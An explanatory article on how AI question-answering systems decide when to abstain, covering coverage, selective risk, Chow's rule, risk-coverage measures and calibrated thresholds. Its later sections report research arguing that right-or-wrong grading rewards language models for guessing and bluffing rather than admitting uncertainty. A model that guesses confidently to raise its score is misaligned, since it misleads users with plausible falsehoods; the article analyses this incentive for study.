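# Risk, coverage and the incentives against answering "I don't know"

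## What it means for an answering system to decline

A question-answering system can either answer a question or decline to. Declining because the system is not sure enough, for example by replying "I don't know", is called abstention. Abstaining leaves the user without an answer, but if the system abstains on the questions it is most likely to get wrong, the answers it does give are more often right. This choice applies both to language models that answer from memory and to answer engines, which search for sources and write an answer instead of listing links.

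Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which can be hard to identify because of poor printing or noise in the device. Chow assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Such a machine could reject a character instead of reading it. Machine-learning researchers still call this a "reject option", and those working on language models often call it "selective prediction". Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that a model is useless in practice if it nearly always answers but is often wrong, or if it is nearly always right but hardly ever answers.

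### Scores, thresholds and three outcomes

Given a question, the system produces a candidate answer and a confidence score, which can be any number used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. If the score is above a threshold, the system gives the answer; otherwise it declines. The outcome for each question is therefore right, wrong or declined.

The score can come from several places. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model state a numerical confidence alongside its answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use a cruder signal in one experiment. The model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Other systems expose no score. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learns to write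 "I don't know" itself, so answering and declining happen in one step. A separate filter can also screen inputs before they reach the answering model, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter usually catches only inputs unlike the training data, since it has no access to the candidate answer.

Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions it chose to answer. If a system receives N questions, answers A of them and gets W of those wrong, then

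coverage = A / N, and selective risk = W / A.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, define selective risk in a general form that can weight some errors more heavily than others. They define it only where coverage is above zero, so a system that declines everything has an undefined selective risk rather than a risk of zero.

The following ten questions, with invented numbers, serve as the running example.

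| Question | Confidence | Candidate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right |
| 2 | 0.90 | right |
| 3 | 0.85 | right |
| 4 | 0.80 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.70 | right |
| 6 | 0.60 | right |
| 7 | 0.50 | wrong |
| 8 | 0.40 | wrong |
| 9 | 0.30 | right |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong |

If the system answers all ten questions, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 40%. With a threshold of 0.55, it answers the first six and gets one wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to about 17%. Declining question 9, which it would have answered correctly, is an example of over-abstention.

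Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves four answers, one of them wrong. Coverage falls to 40%, but selective risk rises to 25%, because the confident mistake on question 4 is now a larger share of the remaining answers. Declining more often usually makes the remaining answers more reliable, but not at every step, so researchers plot the whole curve of risk against coverage rather than rely on a single point.

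### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two senses. It is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. It discriminates well if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. In the example, the average confidence is 0.62 and six of the ten answers are right, so the scores are about correct on average, though ten questions are far too few to check each level of confidence. Discrimination can be measured by pairing each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of the 24 pairs.

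Neither calibration nor the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones guarantees the other. If the same ten candidate answers all get a confidence of 0.60 and six are right, the score is perfectly calibrated. But it is useless for deciding which answers to decline, because any threshold accepts either all ten or none. If each right answer instead gets 0.02 and each wrong answer 0.01, the score is badly calibrated, because every answer given a 2% chance of being right is in fact right. Yet a threshold of 0.015 accepts all the right answers and declines all the wrong ones, giving 60% coverage with no errors.

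For this reason, Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about error rates. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when all its answers are wrong and the highest possible when they are all right.

The constant score of 0.60, however, is calibrated only over the group as a whole. A score that equalled the true probability of being right on each question, given everything the system can observe about it, would rank the answers at least as well on average as any other score based on the same information. Comparing stated confidence with how often the answers are right does not distinguish this ideal score from the constant one, so good calibration alone is little evidence of whether a system will decline the right questions.

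Whether the numerical values of the confidence scores matter, or only their ranking, depends on how the threshold is set. An operator who wants to answer the safest 60% of questions needs only the ranking. So does an operator who can try thresholds on questions with known answers until the error rate is acceptable. The numerical values matter when the threshold is a probability fixed in advance according to how harmful a mistake would be.

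### Chow's rule

Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and let a wrong answer lose L points, where L is the error penalty. Write p for the probability that the candidate answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L.

Declining earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore the better choice only if p − (1 − p)L > 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

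p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. At exactly p = t the two choices are worth the same. Kalai and colleagues test language models with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which give thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Applied to the ten questions, with an answer only where confidence is strictly above t, the rule produces these scores:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Answered | Right | Wrong | Points | Points for answering all ten |
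|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −30 |

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and declining never raises the expected score, which is the basis of the argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. The row for L = 3 shows that the rule is optimal on average but not in every sample. If the stated confidences were the true probabilities, the first four answers would earn 2 points in expectation. But the wrong answer to question 4 cancels the gains from the other three, so the system only matches the always-abstain baseline, the score of a system that declines every question.

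Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, later derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the optimal rule. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restate the rule for a choice between two classes: reject the case if the probability of the more probable class is below t, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. They require t to be at least one half, because the more probable of two classes always has a probability of at least one half. For an open question, the probability of the best answer has no such minimum. It may be only 5%, and with L = 0 the answer is still worth giving.

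Other authors score the outcomes differently but reach the same decision rule. Franc and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a right answer and a fixed ε to declining, so the system should answer when 1 − p is below ε. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) accordingly writes the threshold as one minus the cost of rejection. This threshold matches the rule above when ε = 1/(1 + L). Kalai and colleagues also describe a version in which errors score 0 and abstentions score t. Giving 75% credit for "I don't know" creates the same incentive as deducting 3 points for a mistake.

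Many operators cannot quantify the harm of an error. They might instead set a maximum selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that an optimal strategy for either problem has the same form as Chow's, which answers cases whose expected risk is below a cut-off and declines those above it. Cases exactly at the cut-off may need a random draw to meet the target. Unlike in Chow's rule, the cut-off depends on the mix of questions as well as on the target.

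A target risk of 12.5% applies to the average over all the answers given, so an individual answer can have less than an 87.5% chance of being right. If we again treat the confidences in the example as true probabilities, the first four answers average 0.875 and together meet the target, although the fourth has a 20% chance of being wrong.

All of this assumes that p is known, but real systems only estimate it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tests its method on remote-sensing images, reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. But the estimate does not have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a rejection cost of 0.2, a system only needs to know that p exceeds 0.8, and whether p is 0.88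 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. With one fixed penalty, then, a system only needs to determine whether p is above or below t. If it must adapt to several penalties, it needs good estimates around each of the corresponding thresholds.

### Kinds of non-answer

Chow's machine had only one way of declining, but a reply in ordinary language can fail to answer for several reasons. Not all of them involve the trade-off between risk and coverage.

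| Kind of reply | What stands behind it | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | An answer exists, but the system does not have it | Yes |
| Question with no answer | Nobody knows the answer, or the question rests on a false premise | Yes, if the reply declines |
| Missing evidence | A needed detail or source is absent | Yes |
| Request for clarification | The question has more than one reading | Yes, if no answer comes with it |
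| Policy refusal | The provider's rules forbid an answer | No |
| Hedged answer | The system names an answer and adds a doubt | No, it is an answer |

Chow's rule applies most directly when a system lacks the knowledge to answer. Whether it should decline depends on the system as much as on the question, because a person's birthday may appear in one model's training data but not in another's. Missing evidence is a much similar case, and for an answer engine it includes a search that finds nothing to settle the question.

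Many test sets concentrate instead on questions that no system should answer as they stand. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, sorts such questions into six groups: those with no known answer, those with a false premise, those whose answer has changed since the model's training, those that depend on personal opinion, those whose context lacks a key fact, and those whose intent is unclear. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is in milligrams per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) distinguishes questions with this sort of gap from those that would remain unanswerable whatever information was added, and suggests that a model which answers anyway has in effect replaced the user's question with a different one. The distinction matters in practice because the dog's owner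 can supply the weight, which makes asking for it more useful than a bare "I don't know".

Questions with false premises fit the scheme least well. Correcting the premise may be the best possible reply, but the grader decides whether that counts as an answer or an abstention.

Graders define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that doesn't answer directly, including one that offers caveats or a partial answer. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) even accept a reply that notes an ambiguity and then answers every reading of the question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* checks its own trained model's final answer for an exact "I don't know". The same reply can thus raise measured coverage under one definition and lower it under another. Automatic grading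 also adds errors. The language model that Kirichenko and colleagues use to detect abstentions was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

Hedged answers are also hard to classify. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple and leaves out phrases such as "I would guess". Counting a hedged reply as an answer is the more cautious convention, because a user may act on the answer and ignore the doubt. But this discards information, since a well-placed "probably" is evidence about p.

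Policy refusals differ from abstentions caused by uncertainty. A model that withholds instructions for making a weapon may be able to give them accurately, and greater confidence would not change its reply. If an evaluation counts such refusals as abstentions, coverage falls for reasons unrelated to the chance of being wrong, and the system appears more cautious about factual errors than it is.

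## Risk-coverage curves and the measures drawn from them

Coverage and selective risk describe a system at one threshold. Both change as the threshold moves, and plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the trade-off this name and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learning system can reach. One of their examples is an operator who will accept at most 2% errors. The curve shows whether any threshold meets that limit and, if so, how much coverage remains.

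### Drawing the curve

We draw the curve for the ten questions of the running example by sorting the candidate answers from most to least confident and accepting them one at a time. After each step, the risk is the number of errors so far divided by the number of answers accepted. The last column shows the same errors divided by all ten questions.

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Latest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk | Errors / all questions |
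|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | wrong | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 50% | right | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 60% | right | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 2 | 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 80% | wrong | 3 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 90% | right | 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 100% | wrong | 4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

Selective risk is a running average, so as coverage grows, the curve rises where the newly accepted answers are wrong more often than those accepted before them and falls where they are wrong less often. It always ends at the error rate for answering every question, which is 0.40 here.

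With thousands of questions, the steps in the curve get smaller, but the low-coverage end is still unreliable. At 1% coverage on a test of 1,000 questions, selective risk is calculated from only ten answers, so one more error raises it by ten percentage points.

El-Yaniv and Wiener focused on the point where risk is exactly zero. They assumed that the rules the learner considers include a perfect one, and had the system decline any case on which two rules that fit the training data disagreed. Such a system never errs, and if the number of possible rules is finite, its guaranteed coverage approaches 100% as the training data grow. But for infinite families, including simple linear rules, they constructed a case in which zero risk means declining everything. Open questions put to a language model rarely come with a guarantee that a perfect rule exists, so an operator who insists on no errors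 should expect very low coverage.

### The area under the curve

Researchers who compare many systems want one number per curve. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which for a finite test is the average of the selective risks at each step:

AURC = (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.29 + 0.38 + 0.33 + 0.40) / 10 ≈ 0.20.

A smaller area is better. Franc and colleagues interpret the area as the selective risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Some papers join the points with straight lines before measuring the area, which gives 0.18 here, so values from small tests are comparable only if they use the same method.

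AURC depends on both the system's accuracy and how well it ranks its answers. If the score in the example ranked all six right answers above all four wrong ones, the selective risks would be 0 for six steps and then 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.40, and AURC would be 0.11. A random order would give 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. E-AURC is the excess over the perfect ranking's AURC, here 0.20 − 0.11 ≈ 0.09.

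E-AURC still depends partly on accuracy, although the subtraction is meant to isolate the quality of the ranking. With many questions, a random order has an E-AURC of −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. This gives 0.31 for a system that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, even though their confidence scores are equally useless. The running example also has an E-AURC of about 0.09, with a ranking far better than random.

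Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite AURC as an error rate in which each error has a weight set by its rank. An error at position k from the top enters every selective risk from step k onwards, so in a test of N answers its weight is

1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N.

The error on question 4 has a weight of 1.10, and the errors on questions 7, 8 and 10 have weights of 0.48, 0.34 and 0.10. The weights add up to 2.01, more than half of which comes from question 4, and dividing by ten gives the AURC of 0.20 again. Zhou and colleagues also show that the usual estimate from a finite test is biased, though the bias disappears as the test grows.

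### AUROC and the generalized risk

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. In the running example, it is 19/24, or 0.79. A random confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

AUROC can mislead because it does not measure how many answers are wrong. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 test images and turned 300 of its least confident right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell to 92.3%, and the altered classifier was no better at any threshold. Yet its AUROC rose from 93.7% to 98.1%, because the added errors all had low confidence and were easy to separate from the remaining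 right answers. Its AURC worsened from 0.44% to 0.61%. Ding and colleagues also prove that for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. The choice of measure therefore matters most when accuracies differ or the curves cross.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different way to combine accuracy and ranking. Their generalized risk is the number of accepted errors divided by all questions, including those the system declined. It is the last column of the table above, and it can never fall as coverage grows. The area under this curve is the AUGRC. With straight lines between the points, starting from zero coverage and zero risk, the example gives

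AUGRC = 0.1 × (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4/2) = 0.13.

Averaged over all coverages, then, 13% of the questions end with the user receiving a wrong answer. Traub and colleagues derive a formula that links this number to AUROC and accuracy (acc):

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)².

For the example this is (5/24) × 0.6 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4² = 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, which agrees with the direct calculation. The 0.08 would remain under a perfect ranking, since the system would still get four questions wrong. The 0.05 comes from the five pairs in the wrong order.

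### Does AURC give confident errors too much weight?

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. On a large test, the weight that Zhou and colleagues derive for an error in AURC is approximately −ln(1 − u), where u is the share of answers with lower confidence. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence therefore counts between six and seven times as much as one at the median, and the weight grows without limit as u approaches 1. In AUGRC the weight is proportional to u, so an error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one at the median.

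As a result, a system can rank its answers better and still get a worse AURC. The system in the running example (A) and a second system (B) each answer six of ten questions correctly. A's errors are at positions 4, 7, 8 and 10, and B's are at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | equal |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.83 | B |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.12 | B |
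| AURC | 0.201 | 0.208 | A |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 0 | 0.33 | A |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 0.29 | 0.14 | B |

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors, those with the highest confidence, caused this. They were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Across six image datasets and 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

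Luo and colleagues point out that a system keeps giving its confident answers as the threshold rises but soon withholds its doubtful ones, so it makes sense for AURC, which summarises all thresholds, to give the confident answers more weight. A user who receives one of only three answers to ten questions cares whether that answer is wrong, not about the seven questions the system declined. In the table, A is the better choice at 30% coverage.

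Part of the disagreement also comes from the test itself. Traub and colleagues require a measure to improve whenever AUROC does, and AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, so any measure that puts extra weight on the top of the ranking must sometimes fail. Their evidence about labels is harder to rebut. If a grader marks a confident right answer as wrong, AURC magnifies the mistake, and automatic graders of language models do make such mistakes. AURC suits an operator who cares about the reliability of the answers given and trusts the grading, while AUGRC suits one who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers that reach users. Neither is much use if nobody would choose most of the coverages being averaged, and Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area over only the relevant range in that case.

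### When two curves cross

The curves of systems A and B cross, so which system is better depends on the coverage wanted. The same happens with language models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six models on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no and maybe. Each model splits the questions into conditions, and a separate verifier checks each condition against sentences from a paper's abstract. The confidence score is the verifier's largest gap between support and contradiction. Two of the models compare as follows.

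| Model | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 90% | Risk at 100% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.656 | 0.675 | 0.650 | 0.464 |
| Mistral Large | 0.663 | 0.651 | 0.625 | 0.443 |

GPT-5.2 is ahead at 80% coverage and behind at 90% and 100%, but its lead at 80% is tiny. All the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 0.005, which suggests that the test had 200 questions and that the lead is one correct answer.

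The same results show that declining can raise the error rate among the remaining answers. On PubMedQA, all six models had a higher selective risk at 80% coverage than when they answered everything, so the first fifth of the questions they declined had a lower error rate than the rest. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that declining reduces error sharply, and the much lower AURC values do indicate that risk falls at lower coverage. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, declining a fifth of the cases cut the risk from about 0.60 to 0.50, and the six models performed almost identically. Abdaljalil and colleagues take this as a sign that when a system declines matters more than which model it uses. But all six models shared one verifier, which supplied both the evidence checks and the confidence scores. One would expect similar curves from that design, so they are little evidence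 of how well GPT-5.2 can judge its own answers.

Luo and colleagues report risk-coverage curves that cross when the model states its own confidence. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a version trained to state calibrated confidence, on six datasets unlike the training data. At 10% coverage, 59.1% of the original model's answers were right, compared with 53.5% of the trained version's. At 50% coverage, the trained version led by 55.3% to 54.9%, a gap too small to rely on. The safer finding is that the trained version ranked its most confident answers less well, even though its calibration error was lower (0.23 compared with 0.40).

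AURC values from different tests are not comparable either. The original Qwen model scored 0.60 on questions that require combining several facts and 0.41 on mathematics. The choice of questions changed the AURC more than most of the paper's training methods did.

### Risk at a coverage, and coverage at a risk

An operator has to choose one threshold, and two simpler measures describe that choice. Risk at fixed coverage is the height of the curve at a given coverage. At 60% coverage, the running example has a selective risk of 0.17. This measure suits an operator who can send a fixed share of questions to human staff. Luo and colleagues report the equivalent accuracies at 10%, 25% and 50% coverage.

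Coverage at a target risk is the highest coverage at which the risk does not exceed the target. In the example, a target of 0.20 allows 60% coverage. Because the curve goes up and down, the search should not stop at the first failure. Accepting four answers gives a risk of 0.25, which misses the target, but accepting five or six meets it. A target of 0.10 allows only 30% coverage.

Both measures are easy to explain to the system's users, but each describes only one point on the curve. Two systems with the same risk at 60% coverage may have very different risks at 30%. Coverage at a target risk can also change sharply when one answer changes. If the answer to question 4 had been right, the example would meet the 0.10 target at 60% coverage instead of 30%.

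### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

One way to reach a target risk is to try thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the one that gives the most coverage within the target. That threshold may have met the target partly by luck, and Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn that it can miss the target on new data in *When should we trust the annotation?*, a study of systems that identify molecules from mass spectra.

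Luo and colleagues, for example, looked for thresholds that would give 75% accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. They used 1,272 questions to choose each threshold and 1,273 to test it. The model trained for calibrated confidence reached 81.0% on the first set and 72.2% on the second. But its coverage was below 2%, so these percentages come from about 21 and 18 answers. If one more of the 18 had been right, the test result would have been above the target. A model trained with a reward based on AURC got 78.9% on both sets at 3% coverage, or about 30 right out of 38. Eight errors in 38 answers are compatible with a true risk of up to about 35%, at 95% confidence, so there isn't good evidence that either threshold meets the target.

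Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, build a safety margin into the choice. Their algorithm, called selection with guaranteed risk, takes a target risk r and a small probability δ of failing to meet it. It works as follows:

1. Collect m questions with known answers that played no part in training, and sort them by the system's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold in the middle of the range and count the answers above it, n, and the errors among them, e.
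3. Compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. This is the value b at which a system with risk b would make e or fewer errors in n answers with a probability of only δ′.
4. If b is below r, lower the threshold to accept more answers. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, for about log₂ m steps.

The bound can fail by chance at each new threshold tested, so δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

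The margin is large when data are scarce. For a single threshold fixed in advance and δ = 0.05, the bound b after n answers with no errors solves (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. Three right answers out of three, as in the running example at 30% coverage, only guarantee a risk below about 63%. Guaranteeing a risk below 5% takes 59 right answers out of 59.

With more data the drawback is small. Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy, chose thresholds on about 5,000 images with δ = 0.001, and tested them on about 5,000 others.

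| Target risk | Risk on the test images | Coverage on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The method uses the score only for ranking, and it would work the same way for a language model whose answers someone can check. The bounds hold even if the score is poor, but coverage may then be low, or no threshold may meet the target. If an automatic grader supplies the known answers, the guarantee covers only errors as the grader marks them.

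### When the questions change

The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same source as those used to choose the threshold. Suppose that, among the answers above a threshold, 5% are wrong on history and 30% on medicine. If nine in ten of these answers concern history, the selective risk is 7.5%. If users' interests shift so that these answers are split evenly between the two topics, the risk rises to 17.5% with the same model and threshold. The error rate within a topic can also change, for instance when users begin to ask about events after the model's training.

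The procedure doesn't detect this because its bound applies only to the old mix of questions. A larger sample of old questions would only have made the bound more precise for that mix. The operator has to grade a sample of recent answers and choose the threshold again. The same is necessary after replacing the model, because a confidence of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in the new version. A target risk also applies only on average, so a user with a medical question in this example faces a 30% risk even when the system meets its 7.5% target.

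### Where a language model's score comes from

All of these curves require a candidate answer and a confidence score for every question. An image classifier supplies both because it assigns a number to each possible label, so Geifman and El-Yaniv could use the highest number as the score. A language model writes free text, so researchers have to construct a score.

| Score | How to obtain it | Main difficulty |
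|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the words or word pieces in its answer | Measures confidence in a wording, and a right answer can have many wordings |
| Agreement between samples | Ask several times and take the share of replies that give the same answer | Costs several runs, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number alongside its answer | Models tend to reuse a few high values |
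| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true" | Needs access to token probabilities, and the same gaps in knowledge can affect the check |

Another option is an outside verifier, such as the one Abdaljalil and colleagues used, which can detect conflicts with the evidence but adds errors of its own.

The choice of confidence score can matter as much as the model. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's tests on ImageNet, a large image collection, the highest label score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage. A score based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network gave more than 20% at the same coverage. Jürgens and colleagues found that uncertainty about individual features of a molecule was a poor guide to whether the system had picked the right molecule, and that uncertainty about the ranking of candidate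 molecules worked better. Their study did not test language models, but it suggests caution about token probabilities, which measure uncertainty about pieces of an answer rather than the whole answer.

Stated confidence is the easiest score to collect, but it produces many ties. Luo and colleagues measured the confidence of a model trained only for right answers, on questions that every version they compared got right or every version got wrong. It averaged 1.00 on the right answers and 0.98 on the wrong ones. On MedQA, answers with a stated confidence of 100% were right only 66.6% of the time. No threshold can be set higher than 100%, so the 75% target was out of reach at any coverage. Rescaling the scores to between 0.38 and 0.62 did not help, because their order stayed the same. The version trained with the AURC-based reward averaged 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones,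 so a threshold could separate them better.

### A closed product shows one point

Someone testing a finished product from outside usually sees only its replies. The tester can count how many questions it answered and how many of those answers were wrong, which gives one value for coverage and one for selective risk. Most benchmark scores likewise describe a single point on the risk-coverage curve.

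If one product has both higher coverage and lower risk than another, it is better on those questions at the settings tested. Otherwise the comparison is ambiguous. Suppose one product answers 60% of the questions with a risk of 17%, and another answers 30% with no errors. They could be very different systems, or both could be the system in the running example, with its threshold at 0.55 for the first and 0.82 for the second. We can't tell from these two points alone whether the second product is better at detecting its own errors or just has a stricter threshold.

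A tester can recover part of the curve by scoring the product's answers independently, for example with a verifier, and discarding the lowest-scoring ones. This gives the risk at lower coverage when the added score is used to select answers. The tester cannot measure the risk at higher coverage, since the product gave no answers to the questions it declined. Over-abstention is therefore hard to measure from outside, because the tester can count the declined questions but not how many of them the product would have answered correctly.

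## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. Accuracy combines coverage and selective risk in one number:

accuracy = coverage × (1 − selective risk).

A system can therefore raise its accuracy by answering more questions, even if most of the extra answers are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps to explain why language models still produce hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The argument runs as follows:

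1. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, leaves the model with errors about facts that follow no pattern.
2. Later training could teach the model to decline questions about such facts.
3. But the best-known evaluations give no credit for declining, so a model that guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that declines.
4. Developers choose and train models with these scores in mind, and so the guessing persists.

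The claim about scores is a matter of arithmetic. The claim about developers is empirical, and the evidence for it is much thinner.

### Why some answer always beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. According to Observation 1 in both versions of the paper, abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

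Suppose a question has k possible answers and at least one of them would earn the point. Even if the test-taker has no idea which one it is, the k answers' probabilities of earning the point must add up to at least 1. At least one answer therefore has a better chance of earning the point than abstaining, which has none.

On a question with k options, the best guess has at least a 1/k chance of being right, so the size of the incentive to guess depends on the format. On a four-option question, even a random guess earns 0.25 points on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, gives the example of an unknown birthday, where a guess has a 1 in 365 chance. Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would raise a model's accuracy, even though it would get about three right and 997 wrong.

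The result holds only if the test-taker knows that the grading is binary and which replies count as abstentions, and if every question has a reply other than an abstention that earns the point. A few tests break this last condition on purpose. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so "I don't know" earns full credit. The proof still applies when the test-taker can use a search engine, because binary grading favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

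In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 reduces the system's errors from four to one but lowers its accuracy from 0.6 to 0.5. The system loses a point by withholding the right answer to question 9 and gains none by withholding three wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A declines to answer whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates. Model B is identical except that it guesses where A would decline. B gets everything right that A does, plus a few lucky guesses, so it scores higher on every benchmark that grades answers only as right or wrong.

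### The survey of ten evaluations

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a test of their own. The four leaderboards use ten evaluations in total.

| Evaluation | Content | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
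|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following detailed writing instructions | Automatic check of each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user requests | Language model gives 1 to 10 | Little |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
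| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Software problems from GitHub | Patch must pass tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that does not grade answers as right or wrong, yet its rubric can also favour a false answer over none. A reply scores 3 or 4 if it does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 if it is fair but has some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer that otherwise looks useful. This is an inference from the rubric's wording, which the language models that apply it may not follow so literally.

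Language models also do some of the grading in the mathematics tests, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes mark long, wrong solutions as correct. As a result, bluffing earns a slightly higher score on average than it would if the grading were accurate.

Kalai and colleagues examined only ten evaluations, which they chose for their influence, not to represent the whole field. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which accept "I don't know", and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. But Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, independently examined four other benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) and found none that rewards declining.

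### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

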